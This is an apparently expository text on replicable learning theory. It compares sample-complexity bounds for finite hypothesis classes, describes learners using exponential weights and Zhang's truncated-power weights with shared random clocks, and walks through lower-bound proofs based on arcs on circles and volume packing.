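It also shows that v and d together do not determine the replicable sample complexity. The class of independent thresholds on two separate rows of 2^(L/2) − 1 points each, for even L, also has v = 2 and d = L. But it has a replicable learner that uses about (log* L)² examples, the square of its private sample complexity. For L = 65,536, (log* L)² is 16, while the lower bound for the hidden sheets is proportional to 65,536. The gap between these two classes is large enough to remain after the squaring, unlike the gap between the two classes of Dharangutte and Sanyal.

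The exact number of samples needed for the hidden sheets themselves is unknown, but it lies between L and L², up to logarithmic factors. The table lists the bounds implied by known results for fixed α, β and ρ, omitting logarithmic factors. The upper bounds assume a countable domain.

| Class | v | d | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on N points | 1 | ⌊log₂(N + 1)⌋ | log* N | (log* N)² |
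| Two independent rows of thresholds | 2 | L | log* L | (log* L)² |
| Hidden sheets (Stemmer and Tsfadia) | 2 | L | L | L² |
| Boxes in k dimensions, N values per axis | 2k | order k·log N | k² + k·log* N | k²·(log* N)² |
| Subspaces of dimension at most k | k | k | k² | k² |
| All functions on k points | k | k | k² | k² |
| Any class with finite d | v | d | v² + log* d | d² |

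## How many samples does a finite class need?

The bound of about d² examples holds on countable domains and grows with 1/α². A class with M hypotheses has a replicable learner that needs about log² M/(αρ²) examples on any domain. Which bound is lower depends on α and on the class. For example, the class of single points has a small d, but its M can be enormous.

In the realizable case, an ordinary learner for a class of M hypotheses can return any hypothesis that fits all n examples, provided n is at least (ln M + ln(1/β))/α. A hypothesis with error above α fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−αn), so with this many examples the probability that any such hypothesis fits them all is at most β. For M = 2²⁰ (about a million), α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the learner needs about 185 examples.

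This learner is not replicable, even if it checks the hypotheses in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits the sample. A hypothesis with a very small error may fit one sample but not the next, in which case the learner returns a different one.

### Estimating every error replicably

The most direct remedy is to estimate each hypothesis's error as if it were the bias of a coin. The learner rounds the training error of each of the M hypotheses to the nearest point on a randomly shifted grid with spacing α/2, then returns the hypothesis with the smallest rounded value, breaking ties by a fixed order. The target has zero training error, so its rounded value is at most α/4. The returned hypothesis therefore has training error at most α/2, and with enough examples its true error is below α.

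Two runs return the same hypothesis if all M rounded values agree. For each hypothesis, the two training errors straddle a grid line with probability at most 2/(α√(2n)). Adding this up over M hypotheses gives at most ρ when

n ≥ 2M²/(α²ρ²).

For M = 2²⁰ and α = ρ = 0.1, this is about 2.2 · 10¹⁶ examples. The factor M² is usual when running M replicable analyses together, because each must fail with probability at most ρ/M. Bun and colleagues point out that going through differential privacy reduces this factor to about M but squares the sample size of a single analysis.

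For some classes, any method that replicably estimates all the errors needs a number of examples that grows at least as a power of M. Suppose each point is a string of M random bits, the i-th hypothesis returns the i-th bit, and the target is the all-0 function, which we add to the class. The errors are then the biases of M independent coins, and estimating these replicably takes about M examples. But a learner has to return only one hypothesis, so two runs need not agree about the errors of the others.

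### Drawing a hypothesis by weight

A learner can draw a hypothesis at random, giving each one the weight e^(−λ·(training error)), instead of returning the one with the smallest estimate. The target has training error 0, so its weight is 1. The total weight of the inaccurate hypotheses must be very small, and there may be almost M of them, so λ has to be of order ln(M/β)/α.

As with the exponential weights for frequent classifiers, small changes in the estimates are harmless, here up to order ρ/λ, or αρ/ln(M/β). The naive method needs a precision of order αρ/M, so drawing by weight replaces M with ln(M/β). Correlated sampling then lets the two runs make the same draw from their similar distributions. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) uses this method to choose from a finite list of hypotheses.

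Requiring this precision for all M training errors at once adds another factor ln M, which makes the sample size grow with log³ M. The exponent 3 also appears in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, which builds its weights from training errors in the same way. In *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, Zhang removes one of the three logarithms by looking at the distribution as a whole:

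1. Suppose the first run draws h from its distribution P, and the second run has the distribution P′. The average of ln(P(h)/P′(h)) is λ times the amount by which the true error of h exceeds its training error on average. The normalizing constants cancel because both samples come from the same source.
2. With these weights, the average training error of h is at most ln M/λ.
3. Changing one example changes the weights by at most a factor e^(λ/n), so overfitting is limited. On average, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 4λ/n times the training error.
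4. The average in step 1 is therefore at most 4λ·ln M/n. The two runs disagree with probability at most twice its square root.

With λ = 2 ln(M/β)/α, the disagreement is at most ρ when

n ≥ 32 · ln M · ln(M/β)/(αρ²).

In the example with M = 2²⁰, this is about 8.2 million examples. The confidence requirement adds many examples here because ln(1/β) is multiplied by ln M/ρ². Every inaccurate hypothesis keeps some positive weight, so a smaller β requires steeper weights, which are more sensitive to the sample.

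### The 2023 bound

Bun and colleagues had reached an exponent of 2 for log M three years earlier, with a learner that gives equal weight to all hypotheses below a random limit:

1. Draw a limit v from the shared seed, at most a constant fraction of α.
2. Put all M hypotheses in a random order, also from the shared seed.
3. Return the first hypothesis in this order whose training error is at most v.

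Two runs use the same limit and order, but the sets of hypotheses below the limit may differ slightly. The runs agree exactly when the first hypothesis that belongs to either set belongs to both. If 1,000 hypotheses are below the limit in at least one run and 990 of them are below it in both, the runs disagree with probability 1%.

The limit must therefore avoid places where many hypotheses have nearly the same error. We divide the range of possible limits into narrow intervals and call an interval crowded if it contains more than ρ/30 times as many hypotheses as all lower intervals together. Each crowded interval multiplies the number of hypotheses counted so far by more than 1 + ρ/30. This number starts at 1 or more, because it includes the target, and never exceeds M. So there are at most about 30 ln M/ρ crowded intervals, or about 4,200 for M = 2²⁰ and ρ = 0.1. A similar count covers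 limits above which the number of hypotheses rises so steeply that too many of them could fall below the limit by chance.

With on the order of log M/ρ² intervals, each of width of order αρ²/log M, a random limit rarely lands in a bad place. Most of the relevant training errors need to be this precise, but not all, because a few misplaced hypotheses hardly change the sets. This avoids the third factor of log M, but the sample size grows with 1/ρ⁴.

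To improve the dependence on ρ, Bun and colleagues run the learner only at ρ = 0.01. They use O(log(1/ρ)) different seeds, so that at least one of them almost certainly has a canonical output. A replicable search for frequent classifiers then finds such outputs with about log³(1/ρ)/ρ² samples, each large enough for one run. The result is

n = O( (log² M + log(1/(ρβ))) · log³(1/ρ) / (αρ²) ).

The exact sample complexity was still open in early 2026. Larsen and colleagues could not determine whether the right exponent of log M was 3/2 or 2, and tentatively conjectured that 1/ρ could replace 1/ρ². A few weeks later, *Replicable Composition* gave another bound for finite classes, with a separate term for confidence.

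### Zhang's learner

In October 2026, Zhang combined a strict limit on training errors with smoothly decreasing weights. The learner needs no estimate of anything beyond the number of errors each hypothesis makes on the sample:

1. For each hypothesis h, count its training errors C_h.
2. Set the power k to 2 ln M, rounded up, or to 4 if that is larger. Set the error budget B to nα/2, rounded down.
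3. Give h the weight (1 − C_h/B)ᵏ if C_h is below B, and the weight 0 otherwise.
4. Draw a random number E_h for each hypothesis from the shared seed. These numbers are independent and follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, like the waiting times between random events.
5. Return the hypothesis with the smallest ratio E_h/(weight of h). A hypothesis with weight 0 has an infinite ratio.

Dividing E_h by the weight of h gives a quotient that is smaller on average for heavier hypotheses, and each hypothesis has the smallest quotient with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Both runs use the same numbers E_h, so they choose different hypotheses only if the change in weights changes which quotient is smallest. If the two distributions are at total variation distance t, this happens with probability at most 2t/(1 + t).

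Whether a learner is replicable depends on how it makes its random draw. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* notes that two algorithms can have the same output distribution on every sample although only one of them is replicable. For example, a learner could give each hypothesis a segment of a line, with length equal to its probability, and return the hypothesis whose segment contains a shared random point. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses each have probability 0.001 in the first run, while in the second the first hypothesis has probability 0 and the last has 0.002. The distributions are only 0.001 apart, but every remaining segment starts one place earlier, so the runs disagree 99.9% of the time. With the clocks, they disagree at most 0.2% of the time.

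### The weights for three hypotheses

Take three hypotheses f, g and h, of which f is the target. Since 2 ln 3 is about 2.2, the power k is 4. With α = 0.1 and a sample of 200 examples, the budget B is 10. Suppose that two runs count the following errors:

| Hypothesis | Errors, run 1 | Weight | Probability | Errors, run 2 | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 70.9% | 0 | 1 | 80.6% |
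| g | 2 | 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 | 29.1% | 3 | 0.7⁴ = 0.2401 | 19.4% |
| h | 12 | 0 | 0% | 9 | 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 | 0.01% |

If the clocks are 0.5 for f, 0.9 for g and 0.1 for h, the ratios in the first run are 0.5, about 2.2 and infinity. In the second run they are 0.5, about 3.7 and 1,000. Both runs return f, although h has the smallest clock.

The runs disagree if the clock of g is between 0.24 and 0.41 times that of f, because the first run then selects g and the second selects f. This happens for about 9.7% of seeds. Almost all of the disagreement comes from g. The hypothesis h is over the budget in one run and under it in the other, but this adds little disagreement because its weight near the budget is small. If all hypotheses under the budget had equal weight, the first run would choose among two hypotheses and the second among three, and they would disagree a third of the time.

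The formula for the guaranteed sample size, derived below, gives 512,000 examples for three hypotheses with α = ρ = 0.1. If the true errors of g and h are 0.0125 and 0.05, two runs of that size disagree about 0.3% of the time, far less than the 10% the guarantee allows.

### Why the cut-off gives accuracy

Every hypothesis that the learner can return has fewer than nα/2 training errors. A hypothesis with true error above α makes at least nα errors on average, and it stays within the budget with probability at most e^(−αn/8). The probability that any of the M hypotheses does so is at most M·e^(−αn/8), which falls to β when

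n ≥ 8 ln(M/β)/α.

This bound involves only the sample, because every seed gives an accurate result once no inaccurate hypothesis is under the budget. Unlike in the exponential version, the weights therefore do not have to become steeper when the confidence parameter β is small. For small error counts, the weight (1 − C_h/B)ᵏ is close to e^(−k·C_h/B), an exponential weight with λ of about 4 ln M/α, which does not depend on β.

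### Why the smooth power gives agreement

One more or one fewer error changes a hypothesis's weight by a relative amount of about k/(B − C_h). This change is large for hypotheses near the budget, but the choice of k ensures that they have little influence. A hypothesis that has used more than 39% of the budget has a weight below e^(−k/2), which is at most 1/M, so all such hypotheses together weigh no more than the target alone.

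Zhang bounds the change in the whole distribution by deleting one example at a time:

1. Deleting an example affects only the hypotheses that mislabel it. A hypothesis h is therefore affected by C_h of the n deletions.
2. The proof works with the square roots of the probabilities, which change by half the relative amount. For a hypothesis not too close to the budget, the squares of these relative changes add up to about C_h·k²/(4B²), which is at most k²/(4B).
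3. Including the hypotheses near the budget and the change in the total weight, the squared changes for the whole distribution add up to at most e²k²/(4B).
4. The examples are independent, so their effects accumulate like the steps of a random walk. The expected squared distance between the distributions from two entirely separate samples is at most twice the sum in step 3.

The average total variation distance between two runs is therefore at most e·k/√(2B). With the clocks, the runs disagree with probability at most twice this distance, or √2·e·k/√B. This is below ρ when B is at least 15k²/ρ². Since B is about nα/2, a sample of 32k²/(αρ²) examples is enough. No further factor of log M appears because the proof does not use a simultaneous bound on all M training errors.

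### The rate and an example

The two requirements together give the sample size

n = max( 32k²/(αρ²), 8 ln(M/β)/α ), rounded up.

It is sufficient for any class with M ≥ 2 hypotheses and any α, β and ρ between 0 and 1. Zhang also proves a lower bound of the same order for the hardest classes. For α ≤ 1/16 and for β and ρ up to 10⁻⁴, the number of examples that suffices for every class with at most M hypotheses is therefore of order

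(log² M/ρ² + log(1/β))/α.

For M = 2²⁰, 2 ln M is about 27.7, so k = 28. With α = ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the first term is 32 · 784/0.001 = 25,088,000 and the second is only 1,478. The learner uses 25,088,000 examples, about 136,000 times as many as the 185 for ordinary learning. (These values of α and ρ lie outside the range of the two-sided result, but the upper bound still applies.)

The figure of 25,088,000 is a sufficient number with loose constants, and the true requirement may be much lower. The exponential weights already achieve the same guarantees with fewer examples:

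| Learner | Sufficient number of examples | M = 2²⁰, α = ρ = 0.1, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not replicable | ln(M/β)/α | 185 |
| Replicable estimate of every error | 2M²/(α²ρ²) | 2.2 · 10¹⁶ |
| Exponential weights | 32 · ln M · ln(M/β)/(αρ²) | 8.2 million |
| Zhang's learner | 32k²/(αρ²) | 25.1 million |

Zhang's formula gives the lower number only when β is below about 3 · 10⁻¹⁹. Its advantage is that the number of examples needed for confidence is separate from the number needed for agreement. In the example, β could be as small as e^(−313,000) without requiring more examples, while the bound for exponential weights grows without limit as β shrinks.

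If the class has 2⁴⁰ hypotheses instead of 2²⁰, k doubles to 56 and the replicable learner needs about 100 million examples, four times as many as before. An ordinary learner needs less than twice as many as before.

The rate describes the hardest class of each size, and many classes are much easier. The class of single points needs at most 800,000 examples for α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, however many members it has. Zhang's formula gives 2.5 billion examples for M = 2²⁰ and the same α and ρ.

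### Examples and computing time

Zhang's learner has to count errors and draw a clock for every hypothesis. This is practical for a million hypotheses but not for the class of all functions on N = 1,000 points, which has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For general classes, any algorithm that can only evaluate hypotheses at chosen points needs a number of evaluations proportional to M, even if it need not be replicable.

For the class of all functions on N points, the learner can save time by using more examples. It divides the points into N/s blocks of s points, chooses the labels of each block separately, and gives each block an equal share of the error budget. A block has only 2ˢ possible labellings. But its budget is smaller by a factor N/s, which makes its choice less stable, and all N/s choices must agree between the two runs. The sample size becomes

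O( N³/(sαρ²) + log(1/β)/α ).

With N = 1,000 and s = 10, each block has 1,024 labellings, and the first term is of order 100 times N²/(αρ²), the sample size without blocks. Blocks of about log N points make the computing time polynomial in N. Zhang proves that when the blocks have equal size, the sample size with blocks is optimal up to a constant factor among learners that label each fixed block using only that block's examples.

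A better way to coordinate random draws between two runs would give an efficient algorithm that needs only about N²/(αρ²) examples. With exponential weights, the learner draws a function on N points by tossing N independent biased coins, one for each label. It can reject a draw whose training error exceeds a shared random limit between α/4 and α/2 and try again, which takes at most 4/3 attempts on average. The difficulty is making two runs with slightly different biases get the same N results. If each coin uses its own shared random number and every bias differs by η, the runs disagree with probability of order N·η. The distance between their distributions can be as small as √N·η, but no known efficient method reduces the probability of disagreement to that level for all the biases that can arise.

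## Why does full agreement cost the square of the logarithm of the class size?

Zhang's learner needs on the order of log² M/(αρ²) examples for a class of M hypotheses, while an ordinary learner needs about log M/α. A proof that the square is necessary must rule out every replicable learner, including improper ones and ones that use the seed in unexpected ways. The proofs use geometry, treating the possible targets as points in a space that a replicable learner divides into regions with one output each. If the sample is too small, too many targets lie near a border between two regions.

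### Cells and boundaries

The coin from the first section shows the argument in one dimension. With a typical seed fixed, any replicable algorithm that estimates the bias p to within α has a canonical output for most values of p. The values of p with the same canonical output form a cell. This output must be within α of every p in the cell, so a cell is at most 2α long, and the interval from 0 to 1 contains at least about 1/(2α) boundaries.

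A sample of n flips determines p only to within about 1/√n. If p is closer than that to a boundary, two samples often put p on different sides, and the two runs disagree. These border zones make up a fraction of order 1/(α√n) of all biases. The algorithm must be replicable for every p, and therefore for a random p, so this fraction can be at most of order ρ. Thus n must be at least of order 1/(α²ρ²), which the randomly shifted grid achieves.

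The same steps work for other problems:

1. Choose the target at random from some family. Some fixed seed is then nearly as accurate and replicable, on average over the targets, as the whole learner.
2. Assign to each target the output that the learner returns most often. Targets with the same output form a cell.
3. One output has to be accurate for all targets in a cell, so these targets are similar and the cell is small.
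4. Small cells have a lot of boundary for their volume, and two runs often disagree near a boundary.

The fourth step requires more samples in higher dimensions. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that estimate N biases at once to within Euclidean distance α. Each cell then fits inside an N-dimensional ball of radius α. The ball has a surface-to-volume ratio of N/α, and by the isoperimetric inequality no cell that fits inside it has a smaller ratio. Border zones of width 1/√n therefore fill a share of order N/(α√n) of the space, so n must be at least of order N²/(α²ρ²).

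The number of samples needed depends on the shape of the cells. If an algorithm rounds each bias on its own grid, the cells are cubes. A cube that fits inside the ball has sides of order α/√N, so it has about √N times as much surface per unit of volume as the ball, and the number of samples rises to N³/(α²ρ²). For N = 100, this is a million times as many samples as a single coin needs, instead of 10,000 times as many. Hopkins and colleagues prove that a replicable estimator yields a tiling of space with little surface, and that such a tiling yields a replicable estimator. Mathematicians have known of tilings with nearly as little surface as balls since the 1950s, but all known methods for finding the cell that contains a given point take exponential time.

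This proof does not carry over directly to classification without label noise. As Larsen and colleagues point out, it relies on the fact that slightly changing a coin's bias hardly changes the probability of any output. But slightly changing a target function can flip the label of a point in the sample, and the learner's output may then change arbitrarily.

### Arcs on circles

Larsen and colleagues proved the first lower bound for replicable learning of finite classes in the realizable case that goes beyond the bound for ordinary learning. Their domain consists of m circles with k points each, where k is a prime number. On every circle, a hypothesis gives the label 1 to an arc of ⌊k/2⌋ consecutive points and the label 0 to the rest. With k = 7, an arc that starts at 5 covers the points 5, 6 and 0. A hypothesis is thus a list of m starting points, and the class has M = kᵐ members. (Its VC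 dimension is 2m, because an arc can give two neighbouring points any pair of labels. The paper states m, but the factor of 2 does not affect the argument.)

All mk points have the same probability, and the learner may know this. Only the target is unknown.

Suppose a learner that uses n examples is replicable and accurate, with α, β and ρ all at most 10⁻⁴. For at least a third of the seeds, the average disagreement over all targets is at most 3ρ and the average failure probability is at most 3β. Once we fix one such seed, the learner is deterministic, so it gives the same output whenever it receives the same labelled sample.

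Two targets are neighbours if, on every circle, their starting points differ by at most one place. Moving an arc by one place changes only two labels, one at each end. For k = 7, moving the start from 5 to 6 changes the labels of the points 5 and 1. The proof uses circles with at least 322·n/m points, so the probability that a sample contains either of these two points on a given circle is less than 1%. Most arcs could therefore move by one place without changing any label in the sample.

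### Neighbours usually share an output

A random step from a random target u to a neighbour u′ leaves each arc in place, moves it one place forward, or moves it one place back, each with probability 1/3. We claim that u and u′ almost always have the same canonical output.

To show this, the proof draws a sample S together with u and chooses the step so that S does not reveal it. The step moves about two thirds of the arcs, and more than 99% of the arcs could move without S revealing it. The proof can therefore choose the moving arcs from those that S does not reveal, while still giving the step exactly the right distribution. S is then independent of u and of u′ separately, although the three are not jointly independent.

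With probability at least 1 − 3ρ, the learner returns the canonical output of u on the sample S labeled by u. The same holds for u′. Since u and u′ give S the same labels, the two outputs are equal, so the two targets have the same canonical output with probability at least 1 − 6ρ, which is 99.94% for ρ = 10⁻⁴.

We now group the targets into cells by their canonical output, leaving out the few targets for which this output has an error above α. A random step still stays within its cell with probability at least 96%, so there must be a cell where at least 96% of the steps that start there stay there. It remains to find how many targets such a cell must contain.

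### Counting with eigenvalues

Let T be a set of targets that keeps 96% of its steps. The proof writes the indicator function of T (1 on T and 0 elsewhere) as a sum of waves, one for each list w of m frequencies between 0 and k − 1. If we replace the value of a wave at each target by its average over all neighbours, the wave keeps its shape, and its height changes by the factor

λ(w) = ∏ⱼ (1 + 2 cos(2πwⱼ/k))/3.

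These factors are the eigenvalues of the graph of neighbouring targets, divided by the number of neighbours. Slow waves have a factor close to 1 because neighbours have nearly the same height, while fast waves average out.

The share of steps that stay in T is a weighted average of the factors λ(w), where the weight of a wave is its share in the indicator function of T. For this average to reach 0.96, waves with a factor above 0.92 must have at least half the total weight. No single wave can have a weight above |T|/kᵐ, where |T| is the number of targets in T, so at least kᵐ/(2|T|) waves must have a factor above 0.92.

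In many dimensions, such slow waves are extremely rare. Each of the m terms in the product has to be close to 1, and the losses add up. The squares of the angles 2πwⱼ/k, taken between −π and π, can sum to no more than about 1/4. The list w must therefore lie in a ball of radius about 0.08k, inside a cube with sides of length k. In m dimensions, such a ball fills only a fraction (C/√m)ᵐ of the cube for some constant C. Hence

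|T| ≥ (c√m)ᵐ

for another constant c > 0. Larsen and colleagues count the slow waves with a longer calculation that does not use the product, and their bound is smaller by a factor of order log m inside the parentheses.

Accuracy limits the size of a cell from above. Two targets in the same cell both differ from the common output on at most αmk points, so they differ from each other on at most 2αmk. Since each move by one place changes two labels, their starting points are at most αmk places apart in total, or αk per circle on average. At most (6αk)ᵐ targets are this close to a given one. Together, the two bounds give

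c√m ≤ 6αk.

The circles must therefore have at least of order √m/α points. If n were much smaller than m^(3/2)/α, the proof could use circles with fewer points than this, which would be a contradiction. So n is at least of order m^(3/2)/α. Since ln M is m·ln k, this is

(log M)^(3/2)/α

up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem describes how the sample complexity grows, but its lower bound is weak for classes of realistic size. With the constants in the proof, the bound is 10⁻⁷·m^(3/2)/(α ln m), which exceeds m/α only when m is above about 10¹⁷. The bound also does not grow as ρ or β shrinks.

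The exponent 3/2 again depends on the shape of the cells. If the learner rounded the start of each arc separately, the cells would be boxes. A random step leaves a box with sides of s places with probability about 2m/(3s), so s would have to be of order m. A ball-shaped cell needs only the volume of a box with sides of about √m places, one side per circle. The eigenvalue bound allows for the best possible shape, so it gives √m.

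### A matching learner for the arcs

A learner can take advantage of these better shapes. Larsen and colleagues give one for the same class and the uniform marginal:

1. On each circle, estimate the start of the arc by the first observed 1 that follows an observed 0. Up to logarithmic factors, this estimate is within mk/n places of the true start.
2. Put all M hypotheses in a random order, taken from the shared seed.
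3. Return the first hypothesis whose starting points are at most αmk/4 places from the estimates in total.

The returned hypothesis differs from the estimated one on at most αmk/2 points, a fraction α/2 of the domain. With enough examples, the estimated hypothesis also has error at most α/2, so the returned hypothesis has error at most α.

Two runs have slightly different estimates, so they accept slightly different sets of hypotheses. They agree if the first hypothesis that either run accepts is acceptable to both, as in the learner of Bun and colleagues that also uses a random order. Suppose the first run returns h, and the two runs' estimates differ by τ places on each circle. On a given circle, the start of h is equally likely to lie on either side of the first run's estimate. If it lies towards the second run's estimate, h is usually τ places closer to the second estimate than to the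 first; otherwise, it is τ places farther away.

The total distance thus changes by a sum of m terms, each +τ or −τ at random. Most of these terms cancel, so the sum is typically about τ√m instead of τm. With 10,000 circles, the change is about 100τ.

The second run rejects h only if this change takes the distance above the limit αmk/4. The number of hypotheses within a given distance grows roughly as the m-th power of the distance, so most of them lie close to the limit, but only a fraction of order ρ lies within ραk/4 places of it. It is therefore enough if τ√m is at most of order ραk. Since τ is about mk/n, the learner needs

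n = Õ( m^(3/2)/(αρ) )

examples. (If k is below about √m/(αρ), this many examples are enough to see every point of the domain, and the learner can simply return the target.) Rounding each start on its own shifted grid would cost about m²/(αρ), because the disagreements on the m circles would add up. The random signs save a factor of √m.

For constant ρ, the upper and lower bounds for this class agree up to logarithmic factors. This left open whether every finite class can be learned with exponent 3/2 and a sample size proportional to 1/ρ. Larsen and colleagues took their failure to extend the learner to other classes as evidence for an exponent of 2, and the similarity of their class to the standard hard examples for ordinary learning as evidence for 3/2.

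### Rare points with unknown probabilities

Zhang answered both questions with a simpler class and a less convenient marginal. The domain has one heavy point, called the anchor, and m rare points. The anchor always has the label 0, and the rare points can have any labels, so the class contains M = 2ᵐ hypotheses. The points' probabilities are unknown and vary together with the target.

A vector t in the m-dimensional unit ball describes both. The rare point i has probability

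8α·tᵢ²,

and its label is 1 if tᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The anchor has the remaining probability, which is at least 1/2 for α ≤ 1/16.

When tᵢ passes from positive to negative, the label of point i flips, but the point has probability zero at that moment, so we can move from any target to any other without an abrupt change in the data. This was also possible with the coins, but not with the arcs.

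The unknown probabilities also add noise, although every label is correct. A point with probability p appears about np times in a sample, and this count fluctuates by about √(np). The square root of the observed frequency therefore fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), whatever p is. Since tᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability, a sample determines it only to within about 1/√(32αn). Zhang makes this precise by proving that the total variation distance between the samples for two vectors t and t′ is at most 4√(αn) times the distance between t and t′. On the circles, by contrast, the uncertainty about the start of an arc shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

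A given classifier is accurate for only a tiny part of the ball. A wrong label at the point i adds 8α·tᵢ² to the error, so for an accurate classifier, the squares of the mislabeled coordinates sum to at most 1/8. For a typical vector in a high-dimensional ball, all the squares sum to nearly 1, and about half of this sum comes from positive coordinates. Any fixed pattern of labels is therefore usually wrong on coordinates whose squares sum to about 1/2. Zhang shows that a given classifier is accurate for at most (24/25)ᵐ of the ball's volume.

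### Packing cells into a ball

For a fixed seed, let the cell of a classifier f be the set of vectors t for which the learner returns f with probability at least 3/4. The rest of the proof compares volumes, scaled so that the unit ball has volume 1.

1. Outside the cells, no classifier has probability 3/4, so two runs disagree with probability above 1/4. On average over the seeds, the space between the cells therefore has volume at most 4ρ.
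2. On the way from the cell of f to another cell, the probability of f falls from at least 3/4 to at most 1/4. By the bound on the samples, two cells are at least 1/(8√(αn)) apart.
3. A cell with volume above 0.97ᵐ is too large for f to be accurate throughout. At least 1/97 of it consists of failures, so such cells have a total volume of at most about 130β. For small β and ρ, cells with volume at most 0.97ᵐ thus fill most of the ball.
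4. Widen every cell by a = 1/(16√(αn)) in all directions. The widened cells do not overlap, and they all lie in a ball of radius 1 + a.
5. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, widening a set increases its volume at least as much as it would for a ball of the same volume. A cell with volume 0.97ᵐ therefore grows to at least (0.97 + a)ᵐ.

The small cells grow by a factor of at least (1 + a/0.97)ᵐ, but the large ball grows only by a factor of (1 + a)ᵐ. The additional growth needs room, and this room must already have existed between the original cells. For small a, the space between them has a volume of about 0.03·a·m or more. Since it can be at most 4ρ, a·m is at most of order ρ, and inserting the value of a gives

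n ≥ c·m²/(αρ²).

For α ≤ 1/16 and for β and ρ up to 10⁻³, the proof gives c ≈ 1.27·10⁻⁷.

For M = 2²⁰, there are 20 rare points. With α = β = ρ = 10⁻⁴, every replicable learner needs at least 51 million examples, while about 231,000 are enough for an ordinary learner. The upper and lower bounds for replicable learning have the same form but very different constants. For these values, the learner with truncated weights from the previous section is guaranteed to work only with at least 2.5·10¹⁶ examples, about 500 million times the lower bound.

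Since m = log₂ M, the exponent of log M is 2. Bun and colleagues had already proved a nearly quadratic lower bound for agnostic learning, but every label in Zhang's family is correct. The factor 1/ρ² also refutes the conjecture that a sample size proportional to 1/ρ is always enough.

### The value of knowing the probabilities

If the learner knows the probability of every point and only the labels are unknown, the same class becomes much easier. The learner can decide in advance which points matter:

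1. List the rare points with probability at least α/(2m).
2. For each listed point that appears in the sample, return the observed label.
3. Return the label 0 for all other points.

The points not on the list have a total probability of at most α/2, so the learner can ignore them. Two runs use the same list, and if both see every point on it, they return the same function. The probability that at least one run misses a listed point is at most 2m·e^(−αn/(2m)), which is at most ρ when n ≥ (2m/α)·ln(2m/ρ). A similar calculation shows that the learner is accurate if n is also at least (2/α)·(m ln 2 + ln(1/β)).

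In the example with 20 rare points, 5.2 million examples are enough, about a tenth of the lower bound for unknown probabilities. The gap widens quickly as ρ shrinks, because the number of examples needed now grows with log(1/ρ) instead of 1/ρ². Zhang proves that on the order of (m/α)·log(m/ρ) examples are also necessary for the least favourable probabilities.

A learner that does not know the probabilities must work out from the sample which points are common enough to matter, and two samples can lead to different conclusions. The simplest case of this difficulty is the class of single points, where the learner uses a random cut-off for the frequency of the label 1. With one rare point, the new lower bound is of order 1/(αρ²), and the random cut-off achieves it.

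### Every class with a VC dimension of at least 2

The lower bound applies far beyond this one class. Take any class with VC dimension v ≥ 2, finite or infinite, and choose v points that it shatters. One of them serves as the anchor and the other v − 1 as the rare points. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a suitable hypothesis for every vector t. A replicable learner for the class must therefore handle the whole family on these v points. Its outputs may also differ elsewhere in the domain, but ignoring those differences can only make two runs agree more often. Hence

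n ≥ c·(v − 1)²/(αρ²)

with the same constant c.

This is the source of the v² in the earlier lower bounds. For classes with v = d, it matches the general upper bound up to a factor of 1/α and logarithmic factors.

The bound needs v ≥ 2 because a class with v = 1 may have no rare point. The class that contains only the all-0 and all-1 functions has v = 1, but a single example reveals the target, so two runs always agree. For classes with large v, every replicable learner needs at least v²/ρ² examples, up to a constant, while an ordinary learner needs v. This holds even if d is no larger than v.

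### Finite classes under a known marginal

The two answers that Larsen and colleagues considered for general finite classes, an exponent of 3/2 and a cost proportional to 1/ρ, are both correct if the learner knows the marginal. Zhang gives a learner for this case that uses

n = O( ((1 + log M)^(3/2)/ρ + log(1/β))/α )

examples for any class of M hypotheses and any known marginal.

The improvement comes from control variates, a statistical technique that estimates a quantity by estimating its difference from a similar, known quantity. The learner first finds a hypothesis g that fits all N examples in the first half of its sample. The error of g is about ln M/N on average. For any other hypothesis h, the learner can calculate from the marginal exactly how often h disagrees with g, which would be the error of h if g were the target. The learner then only has to estimate a correction from the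 second half of the sample, and an example contributes to the correction only if g mislabels it. Such examples are rare, so the estimate fluctuates by only about √(ln M)/N, whereas a direct estimate of an error of size α fluctuates by about √(α/N).

The learner then draws a hypothesis with exponential weights, as in the previous section. These weights multiply any fluctuation in the estimates by a factor of order ln M/α. For the direct estimates, the multiplied fluctuation is ln M/√(αN), and keeping it below ρ requires about ln² M/(αρ²) examples. For the corrected estimates, it is (ln M)^(3/2)/(αN), which requires only about (ln M)^(3/2)/(αρ) examples. To ensure accuracy, the learner considers only hypotheses within a certain distance of g, and it uses the shared seed to draw this distance between α/4 and α/2.

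For M = 2²⁰, α = ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, Zhang's formula gives about 1.5 million examples, compared with 25.1 million for an unknown marginal. Lowering ρ to 0.01 raises these counts to 14.7 million and 2.5 billion.

Neither exponent can be lower in general, even if the marginal is uniform. For the dependence on ρ, a single row of thresholds is enough to show this. Suppose a row of k points has total probability of order α, large enough that its two ends need different outputs. Then, for any seed, the canonical output must change somewhere along the row. Targets with adjacent cuts differ at a single point of probability about α/k, so a sample of n examples distinguishes them with probability at most about nα/k. The change must therefore extend over about k/(nα) targets, a fraction 1/(nα) of the row, and two runs often disagree for each of these targets. If k is at least about 1/ρ, keeping this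 fraction below ρ requires n to be of order 1/(αρ), although log M is only about log(1/ρ). Therefore, if b is below 1, no bound of the form ρ^(−b) times a fixed polynomial in log M can hold for all classes.

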